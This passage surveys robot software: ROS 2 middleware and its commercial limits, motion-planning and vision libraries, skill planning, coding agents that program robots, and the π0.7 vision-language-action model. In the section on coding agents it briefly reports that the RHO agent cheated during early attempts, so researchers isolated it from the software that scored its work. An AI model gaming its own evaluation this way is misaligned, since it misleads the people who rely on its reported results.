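
Willow Garage designed ROS for research, and companies that put it into products ran into three main problems. Nodes found one another through a central program, the master, so the whole system depended on it. Messages relied on TCP, a standard internet protocol that can slow down and resend data after an interruption, so they often arrived late over Wi-Fi. ROS also had no built-in security. Its developers tried to patch these faults but eventually decided to redesign the system, and released the first full version of the redesign, ROS 2, in December 2017.

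ROS 2 uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS) for communication, an open standard already used in military systems, spacecraft and finance. Under DDS, nodes announce themselves on the network, and a publisher connects directly to a subscriber when their topic, message type and delivery settings are compatible. OTTO could not test more than 25 robots on one shared ROS 1 network, but it ran fleets of over 100 after switching to ROS 2.

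Engineers choose the delivery settings for each topic. In the cup example, camera images can go out as "best effort", because a new picture soon replaces a lost one. A command to release the cup should be "reliable", which means the sender repeats it until the receiver confirms it. The map needs a setting that stores the last message for nodes that start late. Engineers can also set a deadline, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* that this only signals a problem and does not make a message arrive on time.

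ROS 2 can check each participant's digital signature, limit which topics it may use and encrypt the messages. This prevents a stranger on the Wi-Fi network from sending commands to the wheels. Developers have to create the keys and write the access rules themselves, so running ROS 2 does not by itself make a robot secure.

A thin layer of software separates ROS 2 from DDS, so that users can change to another communication product without rewriting their nodes. According to Open Robotics, the release of May 2025 was the first to give full support to Zenoh, an alternative to DDS designed for wireless and other unreliable networks. The current release, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* promises support until May 2031. Support for ROS 1 ended in May 2025, as Waseem (2026) notes in *What Is ROS?*

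Open Robotics counted 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85% more than in 2024, even though it lost most of the data for July. Its *2025 ROS Metrics Report* gives ROS 2 a share of 91.2%, up from just under 40% in October 2022 in the *2022 ROS Metrics Report*. Over those three years, the organisation's private list of companies using ROS grew from more than 740 to 1,579. ROS use is growing, but these numbers do not measure how many robots run it, because a company's test servers may download the same package every day and a robot that never updates downloads it only once.

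### How much delay the messages add

Macenski and colleagues measured the delay by sending 1,000 messages a second from one node to another. When the nodes ran as separate programs, 95% of messages smaller than 1 megabyte arrived within a millisecond. At 8 megabytes, the delay rose to 7.85 milliseconds and the sending rate fell to 213 messages a second. When both nodes ran inside one program, the delay stayed below a millisecond for all messages under 8 megabytes, because ROS 2 passed the data's location in memory instead of copying the data.

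A small colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels is about 0.9 megabytes, and the cup robot's camera takes one every 33 milliseconds, so a delay of less than a millisecond makes no practical difference. The same delay would matter to a legged robot that corrects its balance 1,000 times a second, because a single message could take up the whole cycle.

*Latency Analysis of ROS2 Multi-Node Systems* (Kronauer, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2021) found that, with default settings, ROS 2 can add 50% to the delay of using DDS directly. The total delay depended strongly on the choice of DDS product. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the 50% applies to small messages, and DDS itself causes most of the delay for large ones. Small messages are fast anyway, so a 50% increase adds little time.

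Waiting inside a node can be a bigger problem. The standard executor, the part of ROS 2 that decides which piece of code runs next, collects a batch of waiting jobs, including each job at most once, and runs each one to the end before it collects more. Suppose one program on the cup robot takes 60 milliseconds to recognise objects and also sends a speed command to the wheels every 20 milliseconds. Three commands fall due while it is recognising objects, but it sends only one afterwards. Casini and colleagues describe this behaviour for the releases from 2020 to 2024. Engineers can avoid some of it by giving urgent jobs their own thread, but that isn't always feasible in a complex system.

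Macenski and colleagues, who develop ROS 2, concede that a program written for one well-defined problem can be more efficient than a set of separate nodes, but argue that nodes are easier to test, reuse and divide among teams. Newer releases address some of the complaints. Lyrical Luth can pass data between nodes on a graphics processor without copying it, and its new executor uses 10–15% less processor time than the standard ones. However, lower processor use does not guarantee that urgent commands go out on time.

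### What companies replace in their products

Companies that sell robots often keep one part of ROS and replace another. Mission Robotics, which makes underwater robots, built its core software directly on DDS. It offers ROS 2 as an interface for customers to add their own cameras and sensors, and at least three customers told the company that this influenced their decision to buy.

Other companies described their replacements in *Challenges with ROS2 on commercial robots*, a discussion on the ROS developers' forum. Nauticus, another underwater robotics company, generally writes its own communication software for acoustic modems because ROS messages are too inefficient for such slow links. Cellumation, which makes industrial machines, wrote its own system for recovering from emergency stops. Under European rules, its machines may not start again until a control device signals them to. To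 let them then resume the interrupted job, the company added a paused state, in which a node stores its task and keeps processing data but cannot order movement.

ROS 2 can also cause trouble when a robot has many nodes. A DDS supplier told Nauticus never to run more than 60 separate participants in a system, and Nauticus solved some of its problems by putting several nodes into one program. Schnattinger reports in *Migration from ROS1 to ROS2* difficulties on networks without multicast, which sends one message to many computers and which DDS normally uses for discovery.

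A thread that asks for problems will attract people who have them. In another thread, *ROS 2 Scaling*, a company with about 400 robots reported several years of use without many serious issues. A developer from Transitive Robotics added that companies with more than 50 robots usually avoid community packages they could not maintain on their own. Many of these packages began as part of a doctoral thesis, and the students who wrote them often have no time for them after graduating.

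PickNik Robotics, a consultancy that sells software for ROS arms, answers doubts about reliability by pointing to the use of DDS in aircraft and cars and to ROS robots in medicine, space and defence. These uses show that a careful company can build a dependable product with ROS 2. But DDS only carries the messages, so its record in aircraft is weak evidence that a downloaded cup-recognition node will be reliable.

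### Faults that many robots share

When thousands of robots use the same software, they also share its flaws. For example, until 2019, the standard executor in ROS 2 ran timed jobs, such as the cup robot's wheel commands, separately from the batches. A later release put them into the batches, and experiments showed that timed jobs could then run much later than before. The change affected every robot that used the standard executor in the newer version.

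*Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy*, a notice from the developers who connect Zenoh to ROS 2, describes another kind of shared fault. An update changed the format of network messages, so old and new versions could not communicate. A fleet owner who updated only half the robots could have left them unable to communicate with the rest. The developers paused distribution of the ready-made packages but kept the change because they thought better performance was worth the inconvenience. They also promised to be extremely cautious about such changes in future.

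A security flaw could be worse, because an attacker who found a way into one robot could use it on others with the same software. Having several communication products to choose from offers some protection, since a flaw in one DDS product does not affect a robot that uses Zenoh. But many users never change the default. According to eProsima's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS*, the company's Fast DDS has been the default for more than 11 years. A flaw in the parts of ROS 2 above the communication layer could affect users of every communication product.

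Sharing also lets one developer fix a fault for everyone, and 110 volunteers tested Lyrical Luth before its release. With private software, each company has to find its own mistakes. However, a shared fix helps only the robots whose owners install it, and a factory may be reluctant to update a machine that works.

### Whether ROS makes robots more general

Quigley and colleagues wrote that the ROS specification is "at the messaging layer, not any deeper". ROS can carry a command to the gripper, but an engineer still has to write a rule or train a policy to determine how hard to squeeze a wet glass or a paper cup.

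Even two nodes with matching formats can interpret the same data differently. The recognition node might report the centre of the cup, while the arm planner takes this position to be the point on the handle where the fingers should close. Both are valid positions, so ROS delivers the message without an error and the hand closes in the wrong place.

A robot that uses ROS can be at any of the five grades of freedom from task-specific programming. The cup robot is at grade 2, because an engineer chose the steps, and clearing the table would require another coordinating node. If a learned policy took over recognition, planning and the choice of steps, ROS could still carry pictures to it and commands to the motors. The robot would be more general because of the policy, which would work equally well with a manufacturer's private messaging system. The same is true of a language model that chooses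 which ROS functions to call.

Programmers used ROS to get the PR2 to open doors, plug itself into a wall socket and fold towels. The robot was universal in Moravec's sense, with one body and many programs, but shared software alone did not make it a generalist robot, because people still had to develop each ability separately.

ROS has helped generality indirectly, by giving researchers more time for the hard problems and a common way to record what their robots sense and do. This supports the infrastructure claim with respect to speed of development. It is hard to estimate how much sooner general robots will arrive as a result, but shared middleware does not seem to be necessary for them. Qviro's *Robot Operating System 2026* (2026), an article from an online robot marketplace, reports that makers of humanoid robots are choosing proprietary AI software instead. If this weak source is right,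 some of the companies with the most ambitious plans for general-purpose robots have decided that they can manage without ROS.

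## Common skill libraries and the programs that combine them

ROS could carry a request to the cup robot's arm planner, but it did not supply the method for finding a path. Robot builders usually take such methods from libraries of reusable code. Four free libraries cover much of what a household robot needs: OMPL and MoveIt for moving an arm, Nav2 for driving and OpenCV for vision. Each handles one kind of job, so a chore such as putting away groceries also needs a program that chooses the functions and puts them in order. For a long time an engineer wrote that program for every chore. A planner can do part of this work, and since 2022 language models have been taking over more of it.

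### What the libraries do

A planner can treat each posture of a seven-joint arm as a point in a seven-dimensional space, with one dimension for each joint's angle. It cannot check every posture, because dividing each joint's range into 100 steps would give 100⁷, or 100 trillion, postures.

OMPL, the Open Motion Planning Library, plans an arm's movements by trying random postures. One of its algorithms, RRT-Connect, grows two branching trees, one from the arm's present posture and one from the goal. It picks a random posture, takes a short step towards it from the nearest point of one tree, and keeps the step if the arm wouldn't hit anything. It then tries to extend the other tree to the new point. Once the trees meet, the branches between start and goal form a path. According to ROS Index's *The Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL)*, the library has more than 40 algorithms.

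OMPL searches for paths, relying on software the user connects to it to report whether a posture is free of collisions. It has no built-in description of a robot or a kitchen. Guo, Tyrovouzis and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Motion Planning Library 2.0*, describe this as a deliberate choice that makes the library easy to combine with other programs. Researchers have also used OMPL to model how large molecules bend. With the new version's fast collision checker, it can find a path in microseconds on an ordinary processor.

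MoveIt adds a model of the robot, which it reads from the robot description file. It also maintains a model of the surroundings from camera data, and passes the search for a path to OMPL, its default planner. According to *Motion Planning*, MoveIt checks for collisions with the robot's own body and with anything the hand is holding. A user can also add constraints, such as keeping a full cup upright. OMPL's path has no timing, so MoveIt calculates how fast each joint can move without exceeding its limits.

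An engineer still has to prepare MoveIt for each robot. The robot needs its own program to report its joint angles and another to carry out the planned movement, according to MoveIt's *The move_group node*. A setup assistant generates most of the configuration files. Coleman, Sucan and colleagues (2014) warned in *Reducing the Barrier to Entry of Complex Robotic Software* that such software becomes harder to set up as it becomes more capable, and that even a powerful framework is useless if people can't get it running.

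Nav2 drives the base. A planner computes a route across the map, and a controller turns the next part of the route into wheel speeds. A behaviour tree, a branching list of actions and fallbacks, decides what happens when one of them fails. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes a tree in which the robot replans its route once a second. If somebody blocks a doorway and no route exists, the robot first erases old obstacles from its map, in case the obstruction is a stale sensor reading. If that doesn't help, it turns on the spot to look around, and then waits for the person to move. Two robots using this system together covered 37.4 miles on a busy university campus. An engineer can change the order of the fallbacks by editing a text file.

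OpenCV is an image-processing library with more than 2,500 algorithms for tasks such as identifying objects, following them from frame to frame and building 3D models. It is by far the most widely used of the four, with more than a million installs a day according to OpenCV, mostly for work unrelated to robots.

| Library | What it receives | What it returns | What another program must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
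| OMPL | Start, goal and a collision test | A path for the joints | What counts as a collision |
| MoveIt | A target position for the hand | A timed arm movement | Where to grip and how hard |
| Nav2 | A destination and sensor data | Speeds for the base | Where to go |
| OpenCV | Images | Outlines, positions and labels | Which object matters |

### Putting a tomato in the fridge

A planner can arrange skills by itself if each skill has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true once it has finished. Suppose a one-armed robot has to move a tomato from the counter into a closed fridge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, a large set of simulated robot tasks, use this chore to show how a task divides into stages. An engineer might define five skills for it:

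| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a place | None | The robot is at that place |
| Open the fridge | At the fridge, hand empty, fridge closed | Fridge open |
| Pick up the tomato | At the counter, hand empty, tomato on the counter | Holding the tomato |
| Put the tomato in | At the fridge, holding the tomato, fridge open | Tomato in the fridge, hand empty |
| Close the fridge | At the fridge, hand empty, fridge open | Fridge closed |

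The robot starts at the counter with its only hand empty, and the goal is "tomato in the fridge, fridge closed". If it picks up the tomato first, it reaches the fridge with its hand full and cannot open the door. The planner searches through sequences of skills, updating its list of facts after each skill, until it finds an order that works: drive to the fridge, open it, drive to the counter, pick up the tomato, drive to the fridge, put the tomato in, close the door.

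The planner derives that order from the five definitions, and if the fridge is already open, it produces a four-step plan from the same definitions. At grade 2, an engineer arranges the skills for every task. The planner removes that part of the work, but someone still has to write each skill and list its conditions correctly. If the engineer forgets to list an empty hand as a condition for opening the door, the planner will produce a plan that fails in the kitchen.

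The list of facts can also become wrong while the robot is working. In a simulated kitchen in *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a freezer door swung shut while the robot was fetching another tray. A planner that had recorded "freezer open" as an effect would have sent the robot to put the tray into a closed freezer. The robot therefore has to recheck the conditions with its cameras before each step and replan if any no longer holds.

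### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Long chores also fail because small errors multiply. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A robot that gets 95% of its steps right will fail at about 40% of ten-step chores. To finish 99% of those chores, it must get about 99.9% of its steps right. Moravec thought buyers would want six months between mistakes. At 100 steps a day, a household robot would meet that standard only if it made no more than one uncorrected error in about 18,000 steps.

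If a robot notices every failure and can try each step twice, its success per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it completes about 98% of ten-step tasks. But failures are hard to notice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written robot programs, reports a test of thirteen systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. If a robot caught 77% of its failures and never raised a false alarm, it would complete about 87% of ten-step tasks. Some failures, such as dropping an egg, also rule out a second try.

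Real steps are not independent either. Wang and colleagues found that failures on a given task tend to happen at the same stage, usually the first one. A robot that can't open a particular fridge will fail every time, however good it is at the other six steps. The formula shows why reliability matters, but it poorly predicts how a robot will do on a specific chore.

### RoboEarth, KnowRob and RoboBrain

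A robot might need less preparation if it could reuse what engineers had already taught another. RoboEarth, a European project that ended in 2014, tried to build a World Wide Web for robots. Its online database stored maps, object models and "action recipes", which list the steps of a task and the abilities a robot needs for it. In the final demonstration, four robots worked in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven. One uploaded a map of the room, and another used the map to find a carton of milk and bring it to a patient.

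KnowRob, which began at the Technical University of Munich, stores general knowledge about objects and actions in a form that a program can reason with. For example, a robot can infer where to look for milk it has never seen from the facts that milk is perishable and that perishable food belongs in a refrigerator. Two of the university's robots used such knowledge and instructions from a website to make pancakes. One fetched the mix, and the other poured it and flipped the pancakes.

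From 2014, Cornell University led RoboBrain, a project to collect knowledge for robots automatically from web pages, images, videos and robot experiments. It linked roughly 45,000 concepts in a single network that recorded, for example, which part of a mug to hold. The researchers used the network to turn spoken instructions into steps, predict what a person would do next and stop a robot from passing between someone and the television.

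None of the three became a general store of skills. A recipe can specify "grasp the carton", but each robot still needs a grasp that works with its own hand and camera, which was the hard part. Experts took a long time to write KnowRob's precise rules, while RoboBrain's automatic collection let in errors. The databases also needed many contributors to be useful, and few laboratories had robots similar enough to benefit from one another's entries. KnowRob survives as research software, but large language models can now supply much of the household knowledge its developers wrote by hand, such as where people keep milk.

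### Language models that choose skills or write programs

SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used a language model to choose from a fixed menu of trained skills. The model estimated how well each skill's description fitted the instruction, and a second network, trained on the robot's experience, estimated whether the skill would work in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest product. Suppose someone says "put the tomato away" while the robot is in the hall. "Pick up the tomato" might score 0.6 for fit but only 0.1 for chance of success, because no tomato is in reach, giving a product of 0.06. "Drive to the counter" might score 0.3 for fit and 0.9 for chance of success, giving 0.27, so the robot drives first. Engineers didn't have to list each skill's preconditions by hand, because the second network learned them approximately.

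In Code as Policies, also from 2022, a language model wrote short Python programs. These could specify positions that weren't on a menu of skills, such as "ten centimetres to the left of the milk". A program could call a vision function to locate the milk, subtract ten centimetres from one coordinate and pass the result to an arm function. It could also repeat a step until a condition was met. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the programs succeeded 80% of the time on long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language.

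These early programs depended on convenient functions that people had written. One such function stacked a list of objects in the right order with a single call, leaving the language model little to do. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by giving 12 models the same seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Success fell steadily as the researchers replaced the convenient functions with basic ones, such as calculating the joint angles for a given hand position. With the basic functions and only one attempt at writing the program, no model matched the scripts of seven experienced roboticists.

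Letting the models see the result and correct their programs closed much of the gap. The best version also used nine helper functions that a model had extracted from earlier successful programs, so AI had produced part of the skill library.

### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and revise them after reading the output. Several groups gave such agents control of robots in 2026. The table compares three of the systems that have results on the same simulated tasks. LIBERO-PRO, in the last column, is a benchmark that moves objects or changes the instruction.

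| System | How it works | Seven tasks of *CaP-X* | Six LIBERO-PRO groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Several models write and correct code during the task | 68.3% | 18.2% |
| *RHO* | An agent writes the whole program in advance | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| *OpenRUA* | An agent works directly in ROS 2 | 99.0% | 91.8% |

In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid waiting for a language model while the robot was moving. Their agent tested and rewrote a multi-file program in simulation beforehand, and the finished program then ran without further corrections. In early attempts the agent cheated, so the researchers had to separate it from the software that scored its work.

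The agent in *OpenRUA*, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, began with almost no prepared functions. It received a terminal on the robot's computer, documentation for ROS 2 and a few basic tools, such as one for saving camera pictures. In one task it had to fit a nut over a peg. Earlier systems succeeded 0% to 9% of the time because their prepared functions gave no access to the force sensor. The *OpenRUA* agent found the sensor, wrote a program that used it and succeeded in all 100 trials. Its average success rate over the seven tasks was also higher than the 82.6% that Chu and colleagues report for the human experts' scripts.

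The agents in the table used models of different ages, so system design explains only part of the differences in their results. All the *OpenRUA* results are from simulation, and the simulated clock stopped while the agent was thinking. Its success rate was much lower, at 39.4%, in a larger simulated kitchen. Chu and colleagues examined 413 failures across their benchmarks. In 79 of them, the instruction left out something the scoring required. For example, the agent pulled a drawer open by up to 136 millimetres when the benchmark required more than 140. Another 140 failures came from undocumented behaviour of the robot, such as its base shifting when the arm pushed against something, and 100 were the agent's own mistakes.

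*Embodied First Exam* gives a better idea of the limits. It has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 kinds of robot, and Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 of the hardest. The best, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, solved 34% using only the robot's sensors and usually without restarts. On the 391 tasks also run with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts, its success rate rose from 30% to 77%. Restarts helped more than knowing exactly where everything was. A household robot can't restart a task in a real kitchen, so the lower figure is more relevant to it, although the researchers had removed the easy tasks.

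*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does without code and without most of the libraries. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes small arm movements such as "move forward by 12.20 mm", and a simple controller carries them out. The same model plans the task and checks the result. It also monitors for problems in the background, and can cancel the remaining movements if it detects the hand closing on the wrong object.

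With a small, fast model, MotorMind completed 66.7% of the ordinary LIBERO-PRO tasks and 53.8% of the altered ones. Its developers compared it with earlier methods that need no task training, the best of which reached 13.3% and 19.2%, but they did not test *OpenRUA*. Switching off replanning cut success on the ordinary tasks to 36.7%, which is consistent with errors multiplying from step to step. In 120 trials with a real arm, MotorMind put a cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or a box 95% of the time, even though a person moved the object during half of the trials. These were short tabletop tasks with easy objects, but they are still better evidence for practical use than a higher score in simulation.

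### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model could help people who were not robotics experts. Eight of the company's researchers formed two teams, one with the AI model Claude and one without, and each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

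Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, because the internet offered several methods and some wrong advice. Even with Claude's help, one team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to catch the robot. Two teams on one day are a very small sample, and people who use Claude at work every day may struggle more than others without it.

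In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks both human teams completed, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Claude also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team it had assisted. Ilie and colleagues note that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve the model's robotics skills.

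Claude still could not make the robot fetch the ball by itself. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control. The human team that got that far had the same problem. The robot's own software handled walking throughout, so Claude did not have to work out how to move the legs.

### General models and the libraries they use

In all these systems, the model that generates the task-specific program was not built for the task, and in most cases it was not built for robots. The best evidence that the model matters comes from tests that changed only the model and added no robot data. On the longest LIBERO-PRO tasks, *OpenRUA* succeeded 24.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 72.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 75.0% with Claude Fable 5.1. In a smaller test, MotorMind rose from 66.7% to 83.3% with a stronger model.

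The libraries give such a model a way to act. It can request a collision-free path instead of calculating one, and Guo and colleagues plan to let language-model agents call OMPL directly. But better models have less need for ready-made skills. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) reports that small models benefited most from convenient functions in the *CaP-X* experiments. The nut task shows that these functions can hold a strong model back if their developers left out a sensor. Drivers, controllers and documentation are harder to do without, because an agent can't move a robot without access to its motors.

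This supports the infrastructure claim but fits poorly with the idea that generalist robots come first. In this approach, a robot becomes more general because the AI that programs it has already become more general, through progress that has little to do with robots. The AI doesn't have to match people at everything, and today's coding agents already let a robot attempt many tasks without an engineer. But a reliable generalist robot built this way would probably need a model that is better than people at a lot of other work.

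Speed is the clearest weakness of this approach. MotorMind took almost four minutes per task on average in simulation, while learned control models trained on those tasks took about six seconds. In a simulated soccer game in *Embodied First Exam*, agents could steer the robot themselves, write a program to steer it or train a neural network to steer it, but only the trained networks won.

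## Learned models that turn images and instructions into movement

The learned models that were much faster than MotorMind are policies, which compute the robot's next movements directly, without writing a program or calling a planning library. Most recent models of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To make one, developers take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it outputs movements.

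Google built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023. Its predecessor, RT-1, had 35 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while RT-2 had billions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces RT-2 to PaLM-E, a Google model that wrote commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", for a smaller model to turn into movements. For RT-2, Google removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to output the movement itself, as a short string of numbers for the hand's position, its rotation and the opening of the gripper. To collect training data, people steered 13 robots through household tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months. RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, whose face appeared only in its internet data, but it still had to learn the movement from the robot data.

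### One cycle of π0.7

Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by five roboticists from Google, announced its model π0.7 in April 2026. The model has about 5 billion parameters in two parts (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The larger is Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters. The smaller has 860 million and produces the movements.

Suppose a two-armed robot has to peel a cucumber. The model receives pictures from a front camera, a camera on each wrist and sometimes a rear camera, along with a few earlier pictures taken a second apart, which give it a short memory. It also receives the angles of the robot's joints and a prompt. The prompt names the task, "peel vegetables", and the current step, "pick up the peeler", and can include further information about how to do the job.

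The vision-language part processes these inputs, and the action part uses the result to compute a run of 50 movements. Most of the company's robots carry out a run in one second. Two six-joint arms with grippers need 14 numbers for each movement, or 700 for a run.

The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the 50 movements before it switches to a new sequence computed from newer pictures. If the cucumber has rolled away, the new sequence is based on its new position. The model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute each sequence on one data-centre graphics processor, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The cycle repeats until the cucumber is peeled.

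### Training the model to reproduce recorded movements

Ai and colleagues give the training objective as

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ( a_t:t+H | o_t−T:t , C_t ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The network's parameters, which training adjusts |
| D | The training data; E_D is the average over it |
| a_t:t+H | The recorded movements from moment t to H steps later |
| o_t−T:t | The camera images and joint positions from the last T steps up to moment t |
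| C_t | The prompt at moment t |
| π_θ | The policy, which gives each possible run of movements a probability |

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the robot's sensor readings and the prompt. The logarithm makes the objective fall steeply when the network gives a recorded movement a probability near zero.

The policy needs probabilities because there is often more than one good movement. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and a mug. In half the recordings the gripper passes 10 centimetres to the left of the vase's centre, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to predict a single sideways position with the smallest average squared error would learn the average, which is the centre of the vase, and the gripper would hit it.

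π0.7 avoids this with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into realistic movements in several small steps. The formula here comes from Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), whose *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* describes DreamZero, an Nvidia model trained in the same way. For each training example, the computer takes a recorded movement *a*₁, draws a random number *a*₀ and mixes the two:

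*a*(*s*) = *s* · *a*₁ + (1 − *s*) · *a*₀

Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). For a recorded movement of +10 (to the right), a random number of −2 and *s* = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. The network receives the mixture along with *s*, the images and the prompt, and has to predict the change from the random number to the recorded movement, *a*₁ − *a*₀ = 12. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and 12.

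When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for. The model draws a random number and repeatedly moves it a short way in the direction the network predicts. π0.7 uses five such steps. With a perfectly trained network, and random numbers that typically fall within 10 centimetres of zero, a start at +5 would go like this:

| *s* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
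| Centimetres to the right | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

At first both routes are equally likely, so the predicted direction points to the middle. But mixtures to the right of centre come more often from right-hand recordings, and this affects the prediction more as the noise shrinks, so the number ends at +10. A start at −5 would end at −10, and the hand misses the vase in both cases. In π0.7 the same process runs on all 700 numbers at once.

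### Using poor and failed attempts

A model trained with flow matching reproduces whatever is in the recordings, including the mistakes. If the robot drops the peeler in a third of them, the model will drop it about as often. Developers have therefore usually filtered out the bad demonstrations, which takes a lot of work and discards much useful information.

π0.7 learns from recordings of poor attempts as well as good ones. People scored each attempt from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake, and the length of the recording gave its speed. The training prompt includes these labels, so the model learns different movements for quality 2 and quality 5. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings for that task reached. Poor attempts are useful in training because they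 show situations that a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into, such as holding a peeler by the wrong end.

Written steps also let a model learn from failed attempts. A robot that fails to clean a kitchen may still have opened the fridge correctly. Once people have divided the recording into steps and described each one, the model can learn "open the fridge door" from it without treating the whole attempt as a good example of cleaning.

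Some details are hard to put into words, such as how the arm should grip the fridge handle. The prompt can therefore include subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a few seconds later. In training, many of these images are real pictures from later in the same recording. Even a failed attempt gives a correct example, because the recorded movements did lead from the earlier picture to the later one. When the robot is working, a separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates the subgoal images. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, so the robot keeps using the old images until the new ones are ready.

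Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the model also works without subgoal images or labels. Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images, because these images make the movement much easier to predict.

Ai and colleagues tested the quality labels on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts with remote-controlled robots. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but those without could get worse. This is good evidence for the method because each pair of models had the same recordings, though the test covered only one chore.

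### What π0.7 does without task training

Physical Intelligence had trained a separate specialist model for each of several difficult jobs, such as making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding laundry. The specialists improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. π0.7, a single model with no extra training for any of the jobs, matched their success rates. It also built more boxes and folded more items of mixed laundry per hour than the specialists.

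All these jobs were in π0.7's training data, which included recordings of the specialists at work. The result shows that one model can have many demanding skills, as the definition of a generalist robot requires, but not that it can learn new ones. A version trained without the recordings from earlier models did worse on every job, so part of π0.7's skill came from the specialists.

π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from training. The training recordings always showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but π0.7 could put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin when asked. Earlier models tended to ignore that instruction.

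Ai and colleagues report that success is often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. A robot that fails at one new chore in four still needs a person nearby. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offered customers a service for fine-tuning the company's latest models on their own recordings, which suggests that many buyers will want to train the models further. Such fine-tuning is grade 3 on the scale of freedom from task-specific programming.

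The size of π0.7 matters as much as its scores to the claim that generalist robots could come before artificial general intelligence. The coding agents that control robots through ROS 2 depend on some of the strongest general models available. π0.7's vision-language part is a small open model that is far worse than people at reasoning and planning, yet a robot running π0.7 can fold laundry and make coffee. Broad physical skill therefore seems to need much less general intelligence when a trained policy controls the robot than when a coding agent programs it.

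### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding data with small, light, two-armed robots. It then tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, but it had trained the model on recordings of them doing other jobs, so only the combination of task and robot was new.

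For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, starting with the shirt flat on the table.

| | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
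| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |

Thirty all-or-nothing attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. Chance matters more, since it could easily move a result from 30 attempts by seven percentage points. The people were also on their first few tries and would presumably improve with practice. So π0.7 did about as well as skilled people using an awkward machine for the first time, which is a lower standard than folding a shirt well by hand.

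The result is still strong evidence of transfer, because π0.7 adapted its movements to the larger robot. The operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. With this kind of transfer, a company could record demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use them on heavy industrial ones.

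### Whether the air fryer task was new

In the best-known test of π0.7, a robot had to open an air fryer, put a sweet potato in the basket and close the fryer. Physical Intelligence had not collected any demonstrations of this task.

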